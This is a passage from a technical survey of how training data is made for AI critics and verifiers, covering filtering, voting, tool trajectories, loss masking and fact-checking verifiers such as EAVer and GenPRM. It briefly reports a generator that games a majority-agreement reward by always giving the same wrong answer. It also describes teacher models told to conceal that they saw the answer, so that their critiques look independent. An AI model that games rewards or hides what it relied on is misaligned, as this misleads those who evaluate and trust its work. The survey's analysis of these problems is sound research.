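Many developers start from critiques that others have published. For *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected public critique datasets to train judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They found that outdated models such as ChatGPT had written many of the judgements, and warned that these may contain wrong verdicts and harder-to-spot errors.

They split the data at October 2024. For the older part, they discarded the judgements, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger open model from Alibaba, write new ones, and kept only those whose verdict matched the human label. They did not re-judge the newer part, and only varied the wording of its prompts. They also used datasets that had human labels but no critiques. For these, the same model wrote several judgements per item, and they again kept those with the right verdict.

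The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 72.1 on four tests of judging, compared with 57.3 for the model it started from. Leaving out the critiques written for the label-only datasets clearly lowered its performance. But Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not report how many of the old judgements were wrong, or test the re-judged data separately, so we don't know how much the repair contributed.

The repair should remove wrong verdicts, provided the human labels are right. It is much less effective against wrong reasons, because the filter checks only which of two replies a critique chose, the weakest test in the invented example. A critique's date is also a crude sign of its quality, since both old and new critiques include sound and unsound ones. Zhang, Cao and colleagues list false statements in model-written data as a remaining risk.

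### Showing the critic a correct solution

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a method they called Mirror-Critique, which shows the critic a correct solution, as GenRM did. Their critic was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, because they wanted good critiques without paying for a large commercial one.

They first trained a generator on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and saved its attempts along the way, which gave them right and wrong solutions without extra work. They then gave the critic the problem, a correct solution and one of these attempts. They told it to go through the attempt step by step, explain why it was right or wrong, and end with "True" or "False", without mentioning the correct solution. As in GenRM, the filter kept a critique if its verdict matched the known answer. This produced 170,000 training examples for a 1.5-billion-parameter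 student and 116,000 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Yang and colleagues then read a sample of 30 critiques that had passed the filter, which few such projects do, and checked whether the content was right as well as the verdict. In the two versions of the dataset, they judged six and seven of the 30 to be wrong, or 20% and 23%. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model that could also see the correct solution, judged five and six to be wrong. These estimates are rough because the sample is small, and six out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Still, about a fifth of the critiques may have been wrong even though the critic was given a correct solution and the filter had approved every verdict.

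One of the paper's examples shows how such an error gets through. The problem is to find the fewest games sixteen football teams must play so that among any three teams, at least two have played each other. If we draw each team as a dot and each game as a line, no three dots may be without a line between them. The generator answered 65. The critique rejects this and gives the correct calculation, 120 − 64 = 56. But its first point applies the condition to the "complement graph", where lines stand for games that were *not* played. This would forbid any three teams from all having played each other, which the problem allows. The filter keeps the critique because its final verdict, "False", is correct.

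The error this method seems most likely to leave in the training data is a reason made up to fit a known answer. A critic that can read "56" in the correct solution can report that 65 is wrong without finding the generator's mistake. The critic is also told to hide that it saw the solution, so its critique reads as though it had worked out the answer itself. The student has no correct solution to look at, but it may learn to announce corrections with the same confidence.

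*ScalePRM* also reports that showing the critic the correct final answer, without a full reference solution, swayed its verdicts on individual steps. The critic approved flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer and rejected sound steps in solutions that did not. A filter that checks only the final verdict misses both kinds of error.

The filter also changed the mix of examples, leaving more critiques that rejected a solution than critiques that accepted one. When Yang and colleagues continued training the student with reinforcement learning on data in which about 75% of solutions were wrong, it soon learned to reject nearly everything. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

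The results don't show how much the students learned from the critiques. With 16 solutions per problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, a majority vote got 55.7% of problems right across five mathematics benchmarks. Using a student trained only on the critiques to weight the vote gave 55.5%. After reinforcement learning, the same student raised accuracy to 58.2%. The corresponding figures for the 7-billion-parameter models were 61.8%, 62.2% and 63.0%. The critiques were still useful, because the base models could barely write critiques and reinforcement learning needed a starting model that could. But Yang and colleagues did not train a student on cleaner critiques, so the effect of the wrong fifth of the critiques is unknown. They suggest that better filtering might improve the verifier.

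### Comparing critiques with each other

Without a known answer or a label, a critique can still be compared with other critiques of the same solution. The experiments in *ScalePRM* compare several ways of doing so. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 8,000 problems eight times each, and Qwen3-32B critiqued the attempts. The team built a separate training set with each of these methods:

- **Single critique.** The critic writes one critique, which goes straight into the training set.
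- **Vote on the final verdict.** The critic writes 16 critiques. The team keeps a random one that ends in the majority verdict.
- **Vote on each step.** The critic again writes 16 critiques, and the majority decides the verdict on every step. The team keeps one critique that agrees with the majority throughout.
- **Critique of the critique.** The critic writes a critique, looks for missed mistakes, false alarms and bad reasoning in it, and writes a corrected version.

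For comparison, the team made another set by showing the critic the known final answer. Each method produced about 63,000 examples from 64,000 solutions, so voting on steps rarely discarded a whole solution. This limits the bias towards short solutions that a strict filter can cause.

The students were 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. One version was trained on only the verdict for each step, and another was trained on both the verdict and the reasons for it. Their average scores on ProcessBench were as follows:

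| How the team chose the critiques | Student learns verdicts only | Student learns reasons and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Single critique | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique of the critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, then a critique of the winner | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Single critique, known answer shown | 66.4 | 63.2 |

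Voting on each step worked best for both kinds of student. It gained 3.6 points over single critiques when the student learned only verdicts, and 5.9 when it also learned reasons. The larger gain is what we would expect if a bad critique does more harm when the student copies its reasons. Asking the critic to review its own work helped less, perhaps because a critic that misses a mistake on the first reading may miss it again. Reviewing the winner of a vote made the student that learned reasons worse.

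Agreement among critiques therefore did slightly better than a known answer. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the voting methods used 16 critiques per solution and the method with the known answer used one. The team did not try 16 critiques with the answer shown, which might have beaten both. The lead for verdicts alone is only 1.1 points, which could be chance.

Students that wrote reasons scored lower than the others throughout the table, but they were more useful for training a generator. A generator trained with rewards from the reason-writing student averaged 41.1% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 34.0% for one trained with rewards from the student that gave only verdicts.

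Voting fails when most of the critiques share a mistake. The team labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the critic's verdicts. Single critiques agreed with these labels on 76% of steps, and the step-by-step vote agreed on 89%. The vote removed over half of the disagreements, but it would have removed more if the critiques erred independently. If each of 16 critiques had a separate 76% chance of being right about a step, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time. The actual disagreement was 11%, roughly eight times what independence predicts. Some of that disagreement may come from mistakes in the hand labels, but most of it probably comes from steps that the critic tends to get wrong however often it tries. On those steps, a vote makes the wrong label look more trustworthy.

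More votes from the same critic would not help much with such steps. Adding a different critic might help if it makes different mistakes, but every critique in a given vote came from the same model. Voting still helped when the team repeated the experiment with a weaker critic, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is the same size as the student. The student scored 61.8 with single critiques and 65.1 with voting on steps.

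Agreement is much less safe as a direct reward. The team also trained a generator by rewarding solutions that matched the most common answer among 16 attempts. This worked about as well as using known answers at first, but training collapsed after 150 steps because the generator had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The critic that writes training data is fixed and is not rewarded for agreeing with itself, so its votes are not pushed toward the same wrong answer in this way.

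### Learning criteria from human critiques

Many tasks, such as creative writing, have no correct solution to show a critic. A human critique is the closest substitute, but few preference datasets include them. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12,000 pairs of replies with human critiques and 48,000 more with only a label for the better reply. They tried to learn from the smaller set what a good critique should mention, then apply this to the larger set.

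Their method trains two helper models alongside the judge. One reads a request and two replies, and lists one to five points that a good critique should cover, such as "Response B miscalculates the total". It first learned to do this from lists that a larger Qwen model had extracted from the human critiques. The other helper compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$ points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the critique's score is

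$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that gets two points right, leaves one out and misstates one scores 4/7, or about 0.57. An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one.

Li and colleagues use the score in a reward for reinforcement learning instead of filtering out bad critiques in advance. A critique that chooses the wrong reply gets 0, and one that chooses the right reply gets $1 + 0.5q$. The judge writes eight critiques of each pair. If all eight choose correctly, a lucky one with $q = 0$ will fall below the group's average and become less likely. But suppose that on a hard pair, six critiques choose wrongly, one is lucky and gets 1, and one is fully sound and gets 1.5. The average is about 0.31, so training still encourages the lucky critique, though less than the sound one. The multiplied reward that Wang, Liu and colleagues used would give the lucky critique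 0.

Li and colleagues measured how many of the judges' correct choices were still based on an unreliable critique. They counted a critique as unreliable if its main arguments agreed too little with those of a human critique, and they used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to match the arguments. The judges were built on Qwen3-4B and on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Training | 4 billion | 12 billion |
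|---|---|---|
| No reward for covering the listed points | 34.2% | 25.8% |
| Lists used only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| Lists used for all pairs, but list-writer not trained further | 33.9% | 23.0% |
| Full method | 28.1% | 17.1% |

The full method reduced unreliable critiques by 6 points in the smaller judge and nearly 9 in the larger. Most of that reduction disappears if the lists apply only to the pairs with human critiques, which supports the claim that the criteria carry over to new pairs. More than a quarter of the smaller judge's right choices and a sixth of the larger judge's still had unreliable reasons.

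The list-writer's training on the 48,000 pairs may explain part of this. Those pairs have no human critiques, so Li and colleagues reward a list if it gives higher scores to critiques that chose the right reply than to critiques that chose the wrong one. This reward doesn't distinguish a sound critique from one that chose the right reply by luck. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the training also ranks critiques by how well they cover the human points, which does distinguish them.

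Another flaw is that the score counts only the points on the list. A critique that covers every listed point and adds a false accusation still gets full marks, while a judge that notices a real fault missing from the list gets no credit for it. Li and colleagues checked whether the listed points were correct, but they did not measure what the lists left out.

Their main test would not reveal such omissions either, because it compares the judge's reasons with human critiques from HelpSteer3, the same collection that supplied the 12,000 training critiques. If its annotators tend to overlook some kind of fault, the lists will probably omit it and the test will not penalize the judge for missing it. Paid code reviewers missed many bugs in McAleese and colleagues' study, so such oversights are likely to be common wherever mistakes are hard to see.

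## How does a critic that uses tools produce training data?

A critic with tools can check an answer by writing and running a short program or searching for a page that confirms a date, as well as by comparing the answer with a label, a vote or a human critique. Its critique then becomes a *tool trajectory*, a record that interleaves reasoning, tool calls and their results.

In one possible trajectory for the solution about Tim's cable bill, the critic writes that the bundle contains two services at 10 dollars each, then calls a program to calculate 2 × 10 × 0.8. The program returns 16. The critic notes that the solution has 8 and marks step 2 as incorrect. The critic wrote everything in this trajectory except the number 16.

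### Why the loss leaves out tool results

With the ordinary fine-tuning loss, a student trained on this record would also learn to predict the 16. Developers can prevent this with a mask:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a token that the critic wrote and 0 for a token that the tool returned. The student still reads the tool's results, which remain in $y_{<t}$ and affect its prediction of every later token. It just isn't trained to produce them.

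The student should learn when to call the tool, what to ask, and what to conclude from the reply. There are two reasons to mask the replies, which means leaving them out of the training loss. First, the tool supplies the replies in use, so training the student to predict search results mostly teaches it to make them up. Second, long replies can dominate the loss. If a critic writes 500 tokens and its searches return 2,000 (invented figures), 80% of the terms in an unmasked loss come from web pages. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) masks the search results in its training data partly for this second reason.

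### Themis: an early verifier trained without the mask

One of the few direct tests of masking gave evidence against it, though the case for masking is plausible. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) trained a verifier called Themis that uses tools before scoring answers to a question. Its seven tools were a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Google and a wiki.

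Three copies of GPT-4 and a group of people made the training data. One copy wrote a wrong answer wherever a question had only a right one. Another chose a tool and its input, people ran the tool and recorded the result, and the third copy wrote the reasons for a verdict. The team dropped trajectories with broken formats, failed tool calls or more than three rounds of tool use, and kept 13,604 training examples. These checks show that a tool ran properly but don't establish that the reasons were sound.

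Themis was built on Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model. With a separate version trained for each tool, it picked the better of two answers 94.2% of the time on its own test set, compared with 75.0% for the same model trained without tools. The team also changed some tool outputs to test whether the scores depended on them. For example, the right answer to a question about New York's weather was "Sunny" until the team changed the weather service's reply to "Raining", which made "Sunny" wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly on these altered cases, so the scores mostly depended on the tool's output.

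Themis's training loss included the tool results. When Li, Chai and colleagues removed them from the loss, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.2%, and from 93.3% to 90.9% for a single model trained on all the tools. Nearly all of the single model's drop came from questions that needed several tool calls in a row, where its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 73.5%. Its accuracy on calendar, weather and code questions did not change.

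Predicting the tools' replies may have helped because the test questions used the same tools in the same way as the training questions, so the replies followed familiar patterns. On 150 comparisons from a different collection, the masked version did slightly better, by 0.8 points before further training and 1.7 points after it. That is a difference of only one to three comparisons, too small to show which version is better. Masking remains the safer choice for search, where the replies are long and hard to predict, but these experiments show that it can hurt performance.

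### GenPRM: a program for every step

GenPRM, one of the critique-writing verifiers compared earlier, learned from trajectories that included code. To make them, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 7,500 competition problems and had a small Qwen model write solutions in numbered steps.

They had no human step labels, so they estimated them from $p_t$, the share of a second Qwen model's attempts (32 to 128 per step) that reach the right answer after step $t$. A common rule counts the step as correct if any attempt succeeds. Zhao and colleagues instead compared the share after the step with the share before it,

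$$P_t = \frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}},$$

and counted the step as correct if $P_t$ was at least 0.8. If a step cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, $P_t$ is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong, although the common rule would accept it.

The teacher, QwQ-32B, then went through each solution step by step:

1. It wrote an analysis of the step in words.
2. It wrote a program to check the step.
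3. The researchers' system ran the program and pasted the output into the critique.
4. QwQ read the output and continued. If the output contradicted its analysis, it usually reconsidered until the two agreed.
5. After the last step, it gave the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it had found none.

If QwQ's verdict disagreed with the estimated label on even one step, the team dropped the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left about 23,000 examples. Some of the dropped solutions probably had sound critiques and wrong labels, because a generator can fail to solve a hard problem even when it continues from a correct step.

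The program's output affects what QwQ writes, but the filter doesn't use it directly. QwQ also chooses what the program calculates, so running code removes arithmetic errors, but the program can still contain a misunderstanding of the problem. If QwQ repeated the solution's misreading of Tim's problem, it would write a program for 10 × 0.8, get 8, and treat the result as confirming the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter students on different parts of the data and tested them on ProcessBench. Each score comes from a vote among eight critiques, except in the first row, where the student writes only a verdict.

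| Student trained on | What it does in use | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Gives a verdict | 60.0 |
| Programs | Writes a program but does not run it | 64.2 |
| Programs | Writes and runs a program | 69.6 |
| Analysis | Writes an analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and programs | Writes an analysis | 79.3 |
| Analysis and programs | Writes both but does not run the program | 79.9 |
| Analysis and programs | Writes both and runs the program | 80.5 |

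Most of the gain comes from the written analysis, as Zhao and colleagues also conclude. Adding code raised the average by 1.7 points, and running it accounted for only 0.6 of them. For the student that had no written analysis, however, running the code added 5.4 points. The rule for estimating labels mattered about as much as adding code, with the stricter rule giving 80.5 and the common one 78.5. Voting also explains part of the gap between the top and bottom rows, because the full student scored 75.2 with a single critique.

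The small average gain combines a gain on easy problems with a loss on hard ones. Compared with training on analysis alone, the full method scored 4.6 points higher on grade-school problems, where many steps are calculations that a program can repeat. It scored 2.1 points lower on OlympiadBench, where many steps are arguments. A short program may test only a few cases of an argument or check something irrelevant.

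### Who labelled the claims?

A long answer about history or science has no final result to compare, so a verifier has to check its claims one by one. EAVer, the search-based verifier from Zheng and colleagues, learned from a dataset in which every claim was already labeled "supported" or "unsupported". An automatic system produced these claims and labels, although Zheng and colleagues call them "gold", a term that often means people made them.

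Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer, searches Google for each one, and judges the claim by the snippets on the results page. They first built it by prompting GPT-4 and GPT-4o. To make a cheaper version, they then fine-tuned two small open models, one from Mistral and one from Meta, on the OpenAI models' outputs. The small model that judged claims reached an F1 of 84.1 on claims labelled by people.

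VeriScore is slow, taking about 100 seconds and about 60 calls to models and search engines for a typical answer. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) ran it on almost 9,000 answers and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce its claims and labels in one pass, with the search results already in the prompt. Their model, VeriFastScore, was 6.6 times as fast, and its scores for whole answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. It labels claims without giving reasons. A simpler version, trained to output only a score for the whole answer, failed on new examples.

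EAVer took its training claims from the VeriFastScore dataset, so they had passed through several models before reaching its teacher. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that VeriScore's errors may carry over into models trained on its labels. In one example they give, an answer said that a rainforest's unpredictable weather can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore turned this into the claim that "navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and labelled it unsupported. The label is reasonable, but the answer did not make that claim.

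One person also checked 401 claims from VeriFastScore's output and judged 8.5% of the labels to be wrong. About three-quarters of those errors were claims the model wrongly marked as supported. This check tested the trained student, so it doesn't give the error rate of the labels EAVer learned from.

More importantly, a claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search snippets, the snippets supported 55% of them, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Because contradictions were so rare, the team merged them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported". Only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims, or 6%, conflicted with the evidence. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers, so the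 claim could still be true. A student trained on these labels learns to judge whether a quick search would confirm a claim, but such a search would fail to confirm many true claims.

### EAVer: how the teacher writes a trajectory

The teacher in EAVer was Claude Opus 4.8, a large model from Anthropic. Its prompt contained a question, a long answer, the list of claims, and the correct label for each claim. It had to write a trajectory that reached those labels but read like an investigation by someone who did not know them.

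The teacher first copies out the claims in an answer. For each claim, it marks its confidence as high, medium or low and names the main subject. Claims with the same subject form a group, so claims about Albert Einstein's prize, birthplace and nationality would go together.

The teacher then works through the groups. If it marked every claim in a group "high", it gives the verdicts immediately. If it marked any claim "medium" or "low", it searches for evidence about the group. The teacher writes a query, then pauses while a program adds the three best-matching passages to its context. It condenses them into a one-sentence note with the important names, dates and numbers, then judges every claim in the group. The note stays in the record, so the teacher can also use it for later groups. At the end, the teacher lists all the claims with their verdicts.

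Zheng and colleagues describe the search as live because each query ran while the teacher was writing, but the program searched a fixed collection of about 1.1 million passages, not the web. The passages were made from the snippets that came with the VeriFastScore claims. VeriScore had based its labels on snippets like these, so the collection probably still contained the evidence behind a label. On the web, a page might have changed, leaving the teacher to defend a label that its evidence didn't support.

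VeriFastScore had a version of that problem. VeriScore searches for evidence on each claim, while VeriFastScore searches for evidence on each sentence, and only 17% of the pages found by claim searches also turned up in sentence searches. When the model was trained only on evidence from claim searches, its accuracy fell by about 20% on evidence from sentence searches. Rajendhran and colleagues had to add a second round of training with both kinds of evidence.

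The filter for EAVer's trajectories kept one only if

- its claims matched the given list word for word,
- every verdict matched its label,
- a note followed each search, and there were at most eight searches,
- none of the teacher's text mentioned an answer key, hints, labels or anything similar.

The team then replaced the teacher's prompt with one that leaves out the claims and labels. Twenty experts spot-checked the trajectories and approved 98% of those they read. The final set has 1,447 trajectories with 19,334 verdicts, 70.4% of them "supported". On average, a trajectory contains 2.2 searches and verdicts on about 13 claims.

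The student's prompt still contains one small piece of the teacher's information, the approximate number of checkable claims in the answer. Someone checking a new answer would have to estimate this number.

### What the student gained

The main student, Qwen3-8B, searched a fixed collection in training but used Google in the tests. One test set came from VeriFastScore and had automatic labels. The other, FaStFact-Bench, is better evidence because people checked its claims and verdicts. Wan, Tan and colleagues built it in *FaStFact* (2025) to test their own fact-checking system. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the benchmark has 400 long answers from five older collections, which range from biographies to practical advice.

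Zheng and colleagues report two main measures: the share of unsupported claims that a verifier wrongly accepts, and *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. A verifier can't get a high macro-F1 by accepting every claim. The table includes FIRE, an older method that searches repeatedly until it can decide whether a claim is supported, run here with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The number of searches is an average over both test sets.

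| Verifier | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | none | 89.7% | 54.3 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 61.5% | 70.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (the teacher) | none | 42.1% | 72.2 | 65.1 |
| FIRE with GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 | 70.6 |
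| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 | 73.4 |

Training reduced the share of unsupported claims that Qwen3-8B accepted from nearly 90% to 36%. The trained model also needed about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, which used the fewest of the older methods. It is still far from reliable, but the improvement is large and was confirmed on human labels.

However, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from training. The untrained Qwen3-8B had no search tool, so the drop from 89.7% to 35.9% combines the effects of training on the trajectories and being able to look things up. Zheng and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an untrained Qwen3-8B with the same tool and instructions, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

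The comparison with the teacher, Claude Opus 4.8, has the same weakness. EAVer's macro-F1 on FaStFact-Bench is 1.8 points higher, but EAVer could use Google while Claude answered from memory. When Claude wrote the training data, it had both a search tool and the correct labels. The result shows that a small model with search can match a much larger one without it on this task, but not that the student has overtaken its teacher.

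Search might not have put the teacher back in front, either. Zheng and colleagues ran four older search methods with GPT-4.1, including FIRE. All four had a lower macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 without search on FaStFact-Bench, but did better than it on the VeriFastScore test. The scoring may partly explain these results, because it counts only the claims that a program could match to an annotated claim by their wording. FIRE's claims matched poorly on FaStFact-Bench, so its score there is based on a different and smaller set of claims.

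The teacher also looks much weaker on the automatic labels than on the human ones. It accepted 68.8% of unsupported claims in the VeriFastScore test, against 42.1% in FaStFact-Bench. The definition of "unsupported" could explain some of this gap. A model with broad knowledge will accept a true claim that no snippet confirms, which is a mistake under VeriScore's definition. For this reason, Wan and colleagues criticise earlier systems that rely on one-line snippets, and their own system reads whole pages.

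### Which parts of the procedure helped?

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of EAVer's procedure one at a time and tested each version on FaStFact-Bench.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | Searches per answer | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 74.1 | 35.9% | 4.1 | 2,474 |
| Claims not grouped | 71.8 | 39.4% | 6.4 | 4,821 |
| Confidence ignored when deciding whether to search | 72.2 | 36.1% | 7.7 | 4,058 |
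| Notes not reused | 72.4 | 40.3% | 5.7 | 4,260 |

Each part adds about two points of macro-F1, but the gains in efficiency are larger. Grouping roughly halves the length of a trajectory, and reusing notes cuts repeated links in the search results from 7.4% to 0.3%. The version that ignored confidence made nearly twice as many searches and was slightly less accurate. A search can return loosely related passages that mislead a verifier about a claim it would otherwise have judged correctly.

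Training on the same 1,447 trajectories also improved five other Qwen and Llama models. Macro-F1 for Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the five before training, rose from 48.6 to 66.0. However, these results again compare an untrained model without search to a trained model with search.

### Can a teacher that knows the answer show real doubt?

EAVer saves searches by relying on the student's confidence ratings, which the student learned from a teacher that had the labels and so had no real uncertainty. The instructions let the teacher use the labels to set its confidence, so that doubtful details would lead to a search. If the labels showed that a date was unsupported, the teacher could mark the claim "medium", search for the date, and appear to discover the problem. The filter rejects any trajectory that mentions the labels, but it can't detect one in which they only influenced the teacher's confidence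 ratings.

Such demonstrations could still teach the student something about uncertainty. Suppose the teacher marked every supported claim "high" and every unsupported one "low". The student can't see the labels, so training would push its probability of writing "high" towards the share of similar-looking claims that are supported, which is a reasonable estimate of the claim's chance of being supported. But when the student is used, it has to write one word. If it always wrote the more likely word, it would mark a claim with a 60% chance of being supported as "high" and might never search for it, even though a search would be most useful for such an uncertain claim.

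A second problem would remain even if the teacher were completely honest. The instructions reserve "high" for well-established facts that the teacher can recall, but Claude Opus 4.8 can recall many facts that an 8-billion-parameter model can't. When the teacher marks such a fact "high" and approves it without a search, the student learns to approve a claim that it can't judge.

Zheng and colleagues did not test directly whether the teacher's confidence was accurate. They checked its format, where the searches occurred and how many there were. They did measure how often the trained student was right at each level of confidence on the VeriFastScore test:

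| Student's stated confidence | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| High | 85.1% |
| Medium | 67.3% |
| Low | 80.4% |

The student was right more often about claims it marked low-confidence than about claims it marked medium-confidence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar and lead to broad queries. For example, a search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so the year is easy to misread. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which produce precise queries.

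These figures don't show that the confidence levels are wrong, because they describe verdicts given after any search. A claim marked "low" should become easier once the student has found good evidence. Testing the levels would require measuring the student's accuracy before it searched. The version that ignored confidence gives the levels some indirect support, because extra searches brought no benefit on average. But the student was wrong about 15% of the claims it marked "high", and it judged many of those without searching.

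A developer could avoid both problems by measuring the student's own uncertainty. The student would judge each training claim several times without search, and the demonstrations would include a search for claims it often got wrong. The labels would then reflect when the student needs to search, and the teacher would not have to simulate uncertainty.

### Correcting only the verdicts

The trained student sometimes gave the wrong verdict even when it had good evidence. Zheng and colleagues tried to correct this with *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected.

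They collected trajectories in which the student had found enough evidence but misjudged a claim, and used each as the rejected half of a preference pair. For the preferred half, they copied the trajectory and changed only the wrong verdicts, so both halves had the same claims, searches and notes. Two separately written trajectories would have differed in many other ways, and training might have accidentally rewarded a longer note or an extra search.

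Let $s(y)$ be the total log-probability that the model being trained gives to the verdict words in trajectory $y$, and let $s_0(y)$ be the same quantity for the model before this stage. With $y^+$ as the preferred trajectory and $y^-$ as the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(s(y^+) - s_0(y^+)) - (s(y^-) - s_0(y^-))\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the correct verdicts more than it did before. The mask here is much narrower than the one for tool results, since it also leaves out everything the student wrote except its verdicts.

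Of the 794 pairs, 405 change "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 make the opposite change, so the student can't satisfy them all by rejecting every claim. This stage made all three student models accept a smaller share of unsupported claims on the VeriFastScore test. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop, from 38.5% to 34.2%, while its macro-F1 rose from 71.8 to 72.3. The Qwen3-8B results in the earlier tables do not include this stage.

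Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students got better at recognising unsupported claims rather than just stricter, but their evidence does not establish this. A verifier that starts out too lenient can also improve its macro-F1 slightly by becoming a little stricter across the board. To rule this out, they would have to show that the trained verifier catches more unsupported claims than before without rejecting more supported ones.

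### OpenReward: learning to search without demonstrations

Another way to avoid a teacher's pretended doubt is to give the student no trajectories to imitate. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, did not fine-tune on fixed trajectories because they thought it would limit the student to preset patterns of tool use. Instead, they trained a judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking the better of two long answers. The judge received extra reward for using suitable tools, but only when it picked the better answer.

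A language model generated over 27,000 pairs of answers without human labels. For each pair, it wrote a question about a document and answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document always counted as the better one.

On new pairs made in the same way, the 7-billion-parameter judge was right 91.3% of the time. RM-R1, a judge of the same size without tools, reached 68.0% after further training on the same pairs. GPT-4o with search tools but no such training reached 62.8%, so tool access alone was not enough.

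However, these labels record how each answer was written, and nobody confirmed that the answer written with the document was always better. On the medical pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the label only 33% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36% (guessing would give 50%), so these strong models tended to prefer the answer written without the document. They may have been misled by confident errors, or the other answer may really have been worse in some respects. The trained judge could also have learned to recognise text based on a source document, which would help it only on these pairs. On two public tests with other kinds of answers, it averaged 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.1% of RRM-7B, a judge that uses no tools.

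## Why does a small verifier still need the tool after training?

Once GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter student had learned to write an analysis, running its programs raised its average score by only 0.6 points. Much smaller verifiers depend on the tool more. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) trained verifiers with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on the judgements of larger models. The students still did poorly on checks that rely on memory, such as those of calculations and facts. T1 uses an outside tool for these checks, which for mathematics is a code interpreter.

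### Checking three-digit sums

Kang and colleagues first asked models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to judge whether additions of three-digit numbers were correct, a task that needs almost no reasoning. As the number of additions grew, the 1-billion-parameter model failed unless it could run code.

A long solution to a competition problem contains many small calculations, and a verifier that misses one mistake can approve a wrong answer. Small error rates accumulate over many additions, as they do over the step verdicts in a long critique. With an interpreter, the verifier only has to copy the numbers into a program correctly.

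### A filter, then a score

T1 checks each candidate solution in two stages. The student first writes a short program to test the solution, and an interpreter runs it. Solutions that fail the test drop out. A learned verifier then scores the rest without using tools. If $f(s_i)$ is 1 when solution $s_i$ passes the test and 0 when it fails, and $r(s_i)$ is the learned score, the system picks

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s_i} f(s_i)\, r(s_i).$$

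This is best-of-N in which a failed test reduces a solution's score to 0, even if it was 0.999, and a passed test leaves the score unchanged. If every solution fails, they all tie at 0, so the formula can't be used to choose between them.

Two incorrect solutions from Zhang and colleagues' work on GenRM show why both stages are useful. One simplifies $-1 + 3(x-8)/2$ to $3x/2 - 23/2$. A program that sets $x = 8$ in both expressions would get −1 and 0.5, so the filter would reject the solution. The solution to Tim's cable problem misreads the word "each", but its calculations are all correct. A program that repeated them would accept the solution, so only the second stage could catch the mistake.

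Each stage has its own teacher. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, generated the examples of the tool-based check. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scoring verifier that roughly matched GenPRM on ProcessBench, supplied the scores. The first loss is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss, with GPT-4o-mini's program as the target text.

The second loss brings the student's score $r_k$ for each step $k$ closer to the teacher's rating $z_k$:

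$$L_{\text{score}} = -\sum_k \big[z_k \log r_k + (1 - z_k)\log(1 - r_k)\big].$$

Neither loss includes the interpreter's output. The student learns to set up a calculation but never has to learn the result.

### How much can a small model memorise?

Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the tool. There are on the order of $M^3$ claims of the form $a + b = c$ with numbers up to about $M$, because each of the three numbers can take on the order of $M$ values. In their analysis, the amount of training data that a verifier must memorise grows like $M^3$ without a tool but falls to zero with one, assuming the verifier uses the tool correctly.

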